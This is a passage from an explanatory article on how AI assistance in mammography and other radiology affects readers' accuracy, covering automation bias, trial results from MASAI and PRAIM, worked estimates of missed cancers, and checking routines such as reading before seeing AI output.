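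The 7% understates how readily participants gave in to a wrong AI answer, because it is a share of all 560 assessments. In many of these, the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, so the AI could not have overturned a correct judgement. However, some participants would probably have crossed the threshold in a second unaided attempt, so the AI may not have caused every change.

Giving the AI almost half the weight may be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite an argument that people should generally move about halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice, and evidence that they usually move only about 30%. Knowing when to move less is difficult. The participants gave poor AI estimates less weight, but didn't manage to disregard them.

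Anchoring may not be the main reason radiologists accept wrong AI answers, since those who formed their own opinion first did not seem much safer in an experiment in Milan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists assessed 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggested categories up or down by one. When the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion first, they followed the altered category in 36% of cases. When they saw it after making their own assessment, they changed a correct rating to match the wrong suggestion in 34%.

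The two percentages aren't fully comparable. Neighbouring categories are easy to confuse, so some readers who saw the suggestion first might have chosen the wrong category without it. The 34% includes only cases in which the reader first gave the correct rating, which suggests that a radiologist can give up a correct judgement even after making it independently. Half of the women had cancer, and the AI was wrong unusually often. The researchers say the results don't show how common such mistakes are in actual screening.

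### Time pressure

The evidence is mixed on whether radiologists rely more on AI when they are in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied less. Research on anchoring is also inconsistent. A time limit strengthened anchoring when people predicted students' performance with AI, but had no significant effect when consumers judged prices.

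In the pathology experiment, participants had only ten seconds for half of the images. They abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 assessments each. However, their estimates in these cases were further off with the limit, by an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance because there were so few cases.

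The stronger evidence comes from all the assessments with AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), average reliance on its estimates rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but small increase.

Relying more on AI may be a sensible response to having too little time. Without AI, the time limit increased the participants' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the average error was 11.7 without the limit and 12.2 with it, so participants who had AI and a time limit still did better than participants who had neither.

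A ten-second countdown is also very different from a radiologist's usual time pressure, which comes from a long list of scans. She can decide which scans to hurry over, and she might well choose the ones the AI has labelled normal.

### Three misses a year

Radiologists who read screening mammograms have very few opportunities to learn when the AI is likely to be wrong, and so when to ignore it. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI misses one cancer in ten. She would see 30 women with cancer, and the AI would miss three of them.

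Chance alone would make this number vary. About 4% of radiologists in her position would encounter no AI misses in a given year, and another 14% would encounter only one. If the AI began missing one cancer in five, the average would rise to six a year, but about one radiologist in eight would still encounter three or fewer. A radiologist's own cases are therefore a poor guide to how often the AI misses cancer.

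She would also overlook some of these cancers herself. A second reader might recall the woman, or the cancer might appear between screening rounds, a year or more later. The first reader learns from the miss only if someone then shows her the old mammogram. At the Nottingham readers' rates, she would spot about one of the three cancers with AI and about two without it. She would therefore miss roughly one more of these cancers a year with the AI, and she would probably not know about it.

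A radiologist who notices three AI misses a year couldn't work out from those what kinds of cancer the AI tends to overlook. She would need many more examples to discover, for example, that it often misses architectural distortions. Even 30 would take her a decade to collect, and the software would probably have changed by then.

With a specificity of 95%, the AI would correctly label about 4,720 healthy women normal in a year, which would give the radiologist good reason to trust a normal result. Searching each mammogram labeled normal for an extra 20 seconds would take her about 26 hours a year, and she would find at most three more cancers. Finding them would matter enormously to the women who had them, but on most days she would see no benefit from the extra work, so she could begin searching faster even if she was diligent and careful.

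Al-Bazzaz and colleagues warn that triage could also change how readily a radiologist suspects cancer, as the high share of cancers in their own experiment seems to have done. Cancer is even rarer than usual among exams the AI scores low, so she might become slower to suspect it there, although any cancer in that group is one the AI has underrated.

By contrast, the same software would flag about 250 healthy women a year. In Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey of American radiologists who used software for brain bleeds, 43% agreed that the AI rarely missed an important bleed, but only 18% agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable. Their views may reflect how the software performed, but false marks are also easier to notice than misses.

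### Ignoring correct advice

Radiologists also reject correct AI advice. In the Cologne experiment, readers in all three groups miscategorized about a fifth of the mammograms for which the AI had suggested the correct category. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both this tendency, which it calls algorithmic aversion, and automation bias.

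People may avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than they do. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* describes experiments that found this, and others in which people, especially non-experts, preferred an algorithm's advice to a human's. It also cites evidence that people are less averse to an imperfect algorithm if they have some control over it.

In the screening example, the radiologist would be right to dismiss about nine in ten of the AI's flags. But if she wrongly dismissed three of the 27 flags on women with cancer, she would miss as many cancers as the AI did in the whole year. She could easily both dismiss too many flags and trust unflagged mammograms too much.

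In a survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, half of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If they behaved as they described, the AI would rarely lead them to report a bleed that wasn't there, but it would also rarely help them catch one they had overlooked. However, the survey didn't compare the radiologists' answers with their reports.

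The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment were also reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted their own, whether or not the AI was right. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations* cites a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, though more when it was correct than when it was wrong. These doctors seem much less willing to follow AI than the Cologne readers were.

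Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how readily people accept an AI's answers, because mistakes have no consequences. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a face-matching study, suggests that participants may agree with the AI more readily when they have little incentive to check its answers closely. A radiologist at work knows that a mistake could harm a patient, although her other tasks could make her less careful.

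AI feedback can still help readers more than it harms them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after seeing correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after wrong feedback. The students among them gained almost as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from wrong feedback (9.6 points).

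### What experience protects against

More experienced radiologists were less likely to follow wrong advice in each of these experiments, but the size of the difference varied. In Munich, false marks had no clear effect on the very experienced readers. In Cologne, very experienced readers gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In Milan, when the suggestion came first, the two most experienced radiologists followed the altered category in 30% of cases, compared with 42% for the two least experienced.

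Experience seems to help most when the AI suggests disease that isn't there. When the suggested category was too high, Dratsch and colleagues measured an average bias score of 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Someone who has seen thousands of harmless cysts and calcium specks has a reason to reject a suspicious category, while a beginner may have only a vague feeling that the image looks normal.

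In the pathology experiment, people with more experience also relied less on AI. On the scale from 0 to 1, the expected difference between participants with less than 5 years' experience and those with more than 15 was 0.18. Only two participants had less than 5 years' experience, so the evidence about beginners is limited.

Confidence in one's own unaided judgement was associated with slightly less reliance on the AI, while confidence when using the AI was associated with more reliance. A radiologist who feels sure of an AI-assisted answer may therefore not have checked it well. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gives a possible reason. When residents who saw the AI output changed their confidence but not their rating, they mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed their rating, they cited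 this trust and the AI pointing out something they had overlooked about equally often.

There is much less evidence that experience protects against AI misses. Experienced readers in Nottingham still found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed, and in the older British trial, detection of difficult cancers seemed to fall most among the best readers.

When the AI mistakes a loop in an artery for an aneurysm, a specialist can dismiss the mark because it shows her where to look and she knows what a loop looks like. When the AI misses an aneurysm, her knowledge helps only if she examines that artery closely enough to see it.

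## Does lighter human reading lead to more missed disease overall?

A reader who relies on AI may overlook more of the cancers that the AI misses and still miss fewer cancers in total, because its marks lead her to others she would have overlooked. The share of all cancers that she misses is

P(AI misses) × P(reader misses, given an AI miss) + P(AI marks) × P(reader dismisses a correct mark)

where P stands for probability. The first product covers the cancers that neither the AI nor the reader finds, and the second covers those that the AI marks but the reader judges harmless. The formula also works for a reader without AI if the last probability is her chance of overlooking a cancer that the AI would have marked.

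### A worked example with 100 cancers

Suppose 100 women with breast cancer attend screening and the AI marks 90 of the cancers. An unaided reader would find 80% of those 90, and a reader who sees the marks would accept 95% of them. These three figures are assumptions, but the sensitivities for the ten cancers the AI misses are medians from the Nottingham experiment, 71% without AI and 39% with it.

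| | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cancers that the AI marks | 18 | 4.5 |
| 10 cancers that the AI misses | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| All 100 cancers | 20.9 | 10.6 |

The AI halves the number of cancers that readers miss, from about 21 to 11. But among the cancers the AI itself misses, the number that readers also miss doubles, from about 3 to 6. About three women therefore get a normal result although an unaided reader would have found their cancers, and they are not the same women whose cancers are found because of the AI.

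The benefit depends heavily on how often the reader accepts correct marks. If she accepted only 85% of them, she would miss 19.6 cancers with AI, almost as many as without it.

It also depends on the AI's sensitivity. Under the original assumptions, the reader's detection improves by 15 percentage points on the cancers that the AI marks and worsens by 32 points on those it misses. The two effects cancel out when

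15 × sensitivity = 32 × (1 − sensitivity)

which gives a sensitivity of about 68%. With a less sensitive AI, the reader would miss more cancers than she would alone.

### Why the AI and radiologists miss the same cancers

A reader who sees the AI's result no longer makes her errors independently of it, which is why the example uses 39% rather than 71%. An AI that misses 10% of cancers and a reader who misses 20% would together miss only 2% if their errors were independent and the reader accepted every correct mark.

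The radiologist's and the AI's errors would overlap even if the radiologist never saw the AI's output, because both work from the same image. Dense tissue may hide a tumour from both. Developers also train the software partly on radiologists' reports and annotations, so it may learn to miss some of the same disease that radiologists miss.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives an idea of how much AI and radiologists overlap in the cancers they find and miss. In mammograms from Norway's screening programme, version 1.7 of the software gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to 45.0% of interval cancers. For the newer version 2.1, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. The update made the software better at recognising cancers that radiologists already found, but not those they missed.

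Judging by these figures, radiologists in ordinary screening seem to find fewer of the AI's misses than the Nottingham readers did. Suppose double reading without AI finds 74 of 100 cancers, as it did in a large Swedish trial. At version 1.7's rates, the AI would give its highest score to about 64 of those 74 and 12 of the 26 that double reading missed. The other 24 cancers would get a lower score, and radiologists reading without AI would have found 10 of them, or about 40%. If radiologists trusted lower scores completely, they could lose those 10 cancers and gain at most the 12 that double reading missed and the AI scored highest.

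This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two countries and because the software also marks some mammograms that score just below the top. Still, it suggests that a radiologist has both less to lose and less to gain by relying on AI than the worked example implies.

### Fewer readers

A screening programme can lighten human reading by using fewer readers, having each reader work faster, or leaving some examinations unread. The best evidence on using fewer readers comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which is also the best evidence on lighter reading overall. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to screening with AI or to double reading without it.

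In the AI group of the study reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read the roughly 7% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. Marks were available only on mammograms scoring 8 or more, and they stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images and switched them on. The researchers told radiologists to recall women whose scores were in the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously harmless.

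Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 compared with 109,692). They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They recalled almost the same number of healthy women (772 with AI and 765 without).

An earlier analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), breaks down the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group and shows why the programme could drop so many second readings.

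| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second reader can add only the cancers that the first one missed. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. MASAI kept the second reader for the highest-scoring group, which should preserve most of that benefit if most cancers are in that group.

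Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer, so the researchers counted interval cancers over the following two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, respectively.

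The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly. The interval also includes no change, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as acknowledging that the trial was too small to show a benefit on this measure.

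Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, so screening missed about 20% with AI and 26% without. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, so the other 65 in the group without AI are unaccounted for. Some of them probably had slow-growing tumours that would show up at the next screening round, which the trial did not cover. Others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them, and chance may explain part of the difference.

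The types of cancer found give some reassurance that the extra cancers detected with AI are not just harmless disease. In situ cancers have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never do. Radiologists found 68 of them with AI and 45 without, but the lowest-grade cases of the most common type, which are the least likely to become dangerous, did not increase.

### What MASAI did not test

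A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. The average number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to about 1.2, but the researchers did not ask radiologists to search less thoroughly. Gommers told The ASCO Post (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*) that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI, because the routine still requires at least one radiologist.

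Lång and colleagues didn't time the readings either. They estimated that the AI group's smaller number of readings would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, but they assumed 50 examinations an hour in both groups. A radiologist reading a low-scoring mammogram alone might have skimmed it because of the score, or searched harder because no colleague would read it too. The trial is therefore good evidence that a programme can drop the second reading of low-scoring mammograms, but much weaker evidence that the remaining radiologist can read them faster.

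The radiologists didn't accept everything the AI flagged. In the first analysis, they were instructed to recall nearly all of the 490 women with scores in the top 1%, but they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. They were also experienced. Only radiologists with more than two years in breast imaging could read mammograms alone, and most of the 16 read at least 5,000 a year.

Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and high scores to make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. Any harm from this influence would fall on women whose cancers the AI had scored low.

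The results for invasive lobular cancer give a faint hint of such harm. Radiologists found 31 of these cancers with AI and 40 without, although they found more of most other types with AI. The difference could easily be due to chance. These tumours can be subtle on a mammogram, and Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI tends to give them low scores, but an earlier study did not support this.

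The effect of AI may also change as radiologists get used to it. Radiologists found 20% more cancers with AI in the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software and trusted it more as recalled women turned out to have cancer. The rise could also be due to chance. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over time, and a trial of one screening round with one AI system cannot rule that out.

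The most direct way to look for complacency would be to compare how many cancers radiologists find among low-scoring mammograms with and without AI. MASAI doesn't allow this comparison because its researchers did not run the AI on the mammograms in the group read without it. Researchers in the German study ran it on both groups.

### Quicker readings

PRAIM, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Software from the company Vara tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest unclassified. Radiologists saw the normal tag in the worklist before they opened the images. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal that the software had tagged as highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious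 area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

Both groups had double reading, but the researchers did not assign women to them at random. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to report it in Vara's image viewer or in their usual one. A woman counted as screened with AI if at least one of her two radiologists used Vara's viewer, and for 59% of these women only one did.

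Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. They recalled slightly fewer women when they used AI (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3), though that difference could be due to chance.

The detection rates are adjusted because the AI group had a larger share of easy, healthy cases. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and switched to the usual one for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. The unadjusted rates, 6.4 in the AI group and 6.0 in the other, therefore understate the difference between the groups. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this, and they gave the most weight to the kinds of examination and the pairs of readers that were common in both groups.

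A simpler comparison also shows higher detection with AI. Among mammograms that the AI did not tag as normal, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 12.5 without. However, in situ cancers account for more than half of the adjusted increase. The detection rate for invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

Much of the gain probably came from the alerts. Radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 examinations that they had just judged normal. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is probably too strong, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.

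PRAIM comes closer than MASAI to testing quicker readings, because radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on highly suspicious ones. But mammograms tagged normal are also easier to read, so radiologists might have read them quickly even without the tag.

### A possible sign of complacency

If radiologists relied too much on the normal tag, they should have found fewer of the cancers the AI had wrongly tagged as normal. They did find fewer, but other figures make it less clear that overreliance was the reason. The table covers only mammograms tagged as normal, with rates calculated from the published counts.

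| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed jointly by the radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 examinations | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 examinations | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists using AI found 20 cancers, but would have found 36 at the rate in the group without AI. This is a fall of 45%, the same as the relative fall in sensitivity for cancers the AI missed in Nottingham.

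The match may be a coincidence, because the numbers are small. If the true rates were equal, 45 cancers would split at least this unevenly by chance about 6% of the time. Three more cancers in the AI group would have made the difference unremarkable.

If radiologists skimmed the mammograms tagged normal, they should also have noticed fewer suspicious spots and referred fewer women for joint discussion. But they referred about the same share of women with and without AI, and recalled slightly more with it. The groups differed mainly after recall, when doctors took biopsies from 4% of the recalled women in the AI group and 7% in the other. Radiologists using AI may have referred as many women but picked the wrong ones more often. Alternatively, the doctors who examined the recalled women may have been more willing to stop without a biopsy if they knew about the normal tag.

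The radiologists' choice of viewer could also have produced the difference. Suppose a radiologist opened a normal-tagged mammogram in Vara's viewer, noticed a worrying lump and switched to her usual viewer to examine and report it. If her colleague had also used the usual viewer, the case would count in the group without AI. Frequent switching should have raised the share of joint discussions in that group, which didn't happen. But switching only for the most worrying cases could explain why that group had more biopsies and cancers at a similar rate of discussion.

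Other features of the study could have hidden complacency. Most women in the AI group had one radiologist who didn't use Vara's viewer and could catch what the other overlooked. In the group without AI, some radiologists had seen the normal tag in the worklist before they switched viewers, so they were not reading entirely unaided. The counts in the table are not adjusted for differences between radiologists, and Vara updated its AI models three times during the study.

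Even if complacency explains the whole gap, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers among 260,739 women, while the alerts led to the diagnosis of 204. The overall balance would still favour AI, as in the worked example, although the 16 women would have been better off without the tag.

The number of cancers that radiologists missed altogether is still unknown. The researchers planned to follow the women for two to three years to count interval cancers, but no results seem to have appeared by October 2026.

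Vara also had a stake in the outcome. Its *PRAIM* page lists Stefan Bunk, the study's second author, as the company's chief technology officer. The researchers have published their data and code, so others can check the adjustment, but no reanalysis can fully make up for the lack of random assignment.

### No human reading

The PRAIM researchers also calculated what would have happened if all normal-tagged mammograms had been counted as normal without anyone reading them. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study. Recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read.

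The detection rate hardly changes because the calculation removes only the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the normal-tagged mammograms, or about one per 7,700 examinations. Radiologists using AI spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these mammograms, so each reader would spend about 84 hours per cancer found.

This calculation undervalues careful reading if radiologists found only 20 cancers because the tag had made them less careful. At the rate from the group without AI, the programme would miss about 36 cancers, which is still only around 2% of those found. The larger uncertainty is how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed, which the study did not count.

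The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the other mammograms as before. If they no longer read the normal-tagged ones, cancer would be more than twice as common among the mammograms they do read, and the Karolinska experiment suggests that this could make them quicker to suspect it. They might then find more cancers but also recall more healthy women.

Alexander Katalinic, one of the PRAIM researchers, suggested a more cautious approach than leaving these mammograms unread. He told Inside Precision Medicine that AI should be able to replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for mammograms tagged as normal.

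Researchers tested skipping human reading of low-risk mammograms in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. cancer.fr reports that they applied two strategies in parallel to mammograms from 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, examinations the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy left 19,917 examinations unread by radiologists, nearly two-thirds of the total.

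Ordinary double reading found 198 cancers. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy found 15% more but recalled nearly 15% more women. This is stronger evidence than PRAIM's calculation because two radiologists working without AI also read the examinations that the AI strategy left unread, and any cancer they found there counted as a miss for the AI strategy. But detection rates leave out cancers that neither strategy found.

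A retrospective Norwegian study reached a similar conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that AI triage of 30,724 examinations could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found. Because the study used past examinations, it can't show how radiologists would have behaved if they had worked this way.

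These results are hard to combine into one estimate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI with a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and a Korean study in which a single radiologist read with AI support. On average, detection was 13% higher with AI, but the plausible range was from 17% lower to 55% higher. The review advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions. More randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

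### Why experiments show harm and screening studies show benefit

The experiments and the screening studies measure different parts of the formula. In the worked example, sensitivity falls from 71% to 39% on the ten cancers that the AI missed, but rises from 79% to 89% across all 100 cancers. Researchers could therefore correctly report either a fall or a rise, depending on which cancers they counted.

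The Nottingham researchers deliberately included many cancers that the AI had missed. In ordinary screening, the drop in detection of such cancers affects far fewer women than the rise in detection of cancers the AI marks.

Readers who see many cancers also become more suspicious, as in the Karolinska experiment, and find more of them without AI, so AI has less room to improve their results than in ordinary screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data showing that the German screening programme found only about 70 to 72% of cancers despite double reading.

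The timing of the AI output may also matter. In both MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists read the images themselves before seeing any AI marks, which may have protected their search from the AI's influence. But they saw the AI's score (in MASAI) or normal tag (in PRAIM) before reading, so any protection was incomplete.

Finally, a harm as severe as the one in Nottingham could be too rare in a screening programme for a trial to detect. At the rate in the first MASAI analysis, radiologists would have found about 8 cancers among the 40,000 or so women in the full AI group who scored 1 to 7. If those 8 were only 39% of the cancers present, as in Nottingham, about 20 of these women had cancer. Unaided readers finding 71% would have caught 14 or 15 of the cancers, so relying on the AI would have delayed diagnosis for 6 or 7 women.

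Some of those women would have had no symptoms within two years, so their cancers would not have counted as interval cancers. The others would have made up a handful of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group, and that total could easily have been 15 higher or lower by chance.

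## Which checking routines keep the reader looking?

AI can help a screening programme find more cancer overall while its radiologists overlook some cancers they would have found unaided. A good checking routine would reduce those misses without losing the extra detections. Most of the proposed routines take time. Researchers have tested some of them on readers, while others rest mainly on argument.

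### Reading first and seeing the AI afterwards

If the software withholds its output until the radiologist has entered her own findings, its marks can't affect her search. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) calls this "delayed prediction" and cites eye doctors who submit their own assessment before the AI results appear. It warns that inexperienced staff may be especially easy to influence, and that some users may feel the extra step slows them down.

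In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two checking routines among 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI results from the start. The other eight had to enter provisional answers first.

When the AI flagged a finding, readers who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, and those who read first did so 65% of the time. When the AI was wrong about findings on which radiologists usually agree, the first group was right 62% of the time and the second 66%. When it was right about them, the figures were 96% and 94%. Reading first therefore weakened the influence of both good and bad advice, and overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups (91% and 90%).

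The experiment provides less evidence about findings the AI missed. The first group reported these findings 7% of the time and the second group 8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The radiologists who read first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. This protects them from wrong advice but also leads them to reject correct advice, and the AI alone was more accurate than either group. Radiologists in a Dutch simulation of lung nodule assessment seem to have been more willing to revise. According to GE HealthCare's *Treat AI like a resident*, a manufacturer's summary of the 2024 study, 20 radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI output, and changed their follow-up advice in 12.

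Delaying the AI output protects the radiologist's search but not her final decision. In the Milan experiment, radiologists abandoned about a third of their correct ratings when they then saw a wrong suggestion. A stricter rule would let her add a finding because the AI marked it, but not remove one because the AI didn't. PRAIM's alert, which appears after a radiologist reads a case as normal, can similarly prompt her to add a finding. The stricter rule would also cause more unnecessary recalls. With AI, the Karolinska radiologists spared about three healthy women a recall for every additional cancer they missed, but half of their cases were cancers. In ordinary screening, where nearly all women are healthy, the rule would cause many more unnecessary recalls for each cancer it kept from being missed.

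Fogliato and colleagues expected reading first to take longer, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. The fastest participant averaged just over a minute and the slowest more than six, so the experiment could easily have missed a one-minute difference between the groups.

On CT, delaying the AI marks until after a first reading probably adds reading time. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung nodule studies, found that reading took 78 seconds longer per scan with second-reader use and 11 seconds less with concurrent use, though neither change was statistically significant. It also argues that reading first preserves radiologists' own skills, since they can't "unsee" marks shown from the start.

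### Where to set the threshold

According to AuntMinnie, the Nottingham researchers recommend lowering the score at which software marks a spot. Doing so reduces AI misses but also adds false marks.

In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the software marks 54 of the 60 cancers and 497 healthy women. Suppose that with a lower threshold it marks 57 cancers and 1,491 healthy women. If each additional false mark takes 8 seconds to dismiss, the lower threshold adds a little over two hours of work per 10,000 mammograms, which a programme could probably manage.

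The larger risk is that readers start dismissing correct marks. At the higher threshold, a reader who accepts 95% of correct marks and finds 39% of the cancers the AI misses would find 53.6 of the 60 cancers. At the lower threshold, she would find 55.3 if those rates stayed the same. But only one in 27 marked women would have cancer, instead of one in ten. If that led her to accept only 92% of correct marks, the gain would disappear.

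The threshold also affects readers' decisions directly. Fogliato and colleagues showed participants the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle if it was 60% or more. Participants who saw this from the start reported 20% of the findings scored 55 to 59%, but 48% of those scored 60 to 65%. Participants who read the images before seeing the AI's output reported 25% and 40%. The triangle influenced readers even though they could see that the scores on either side of the threshold were close. A department that moves its threshold should therefore expect radiologists to report different findings, even if it also shows them the scores.

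A threshold that suits a screening clinic may not suit an emergency department, where disease is more common. Nina Kottler explains in Orenstein's *Getting Along With AI* (2025) that the AI's positive results therefore deserve more trust in an emergency department, and its negative results less.

### Showing how certain the AI is

Software could also tell radiologists when not to rely on it. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system presented at the Radiological Society of North America conference in December 2026. It sorts mammogram results into reliable positives, reliable negatives, and uncertain results, for which radiologists should use their own judgement. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital and one of the researchers, says ordinary software can be confident and wrong, which encourages automation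 bias.

Mean sensitivity was 95% with the new system (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading. Specificity did not differ significantly. Radiologists seem to have taken part, since Hall includes a comparison with unassisted reading and Bahl calls for "larger reader studies", but Hall doesn't give the number of readers or cases. He also reports no reading times or eye movements, so the results don't show whether the uncertain zone made anyone search harder.

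The set must have contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does, because only 66.4% of the mammograms that unassisted readers called normal really were normal. In a screening programme where six women in 1,000 have cancer, that figure would be 99.4% even if a reader called every mammogram normal.

The uncertain zone should help radiologists catch cancers that the AI misses but marks as uncertain. It can't help when the AI labels a cancer "reliable negative", and that label might reassure the radiologist more than an ordinary low score would. The zones add no step to the reading, though a radiologist who acts on the uncertain label should spend longer on those mammograms.

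### Boxes, explanations and the patient's file

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) presented the same AI results in different ways. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, four times at least a month apart, and decided each time whether each patient needed a CT. The researchers made up the AI results and deliberately got 12 wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy X-rays abnormal.

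In one session, the radiologists had no AI. In another, they saw a label of "Normal" or "Abnormal" and were told it would stay in the patient's file. In a third, they saw the same labels but believed the researchers would delete them. In the last, the labels stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious area on each X-ray labelled abnormal.

| | No AI | Label, kept | Label, deleted | Label and box, kept |
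|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the cancers the AI called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Sent for CT, of the healthy X-rays the AI called abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results led radiologists to make more errors in every version. Radiologists were somewhat more willing to contradict a false "Abnormal" when they believed the label would be deleted. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its answer is on record. Radiologists who believed the label would be deleted also missed fewer cancers, but that difference could be due to chance.

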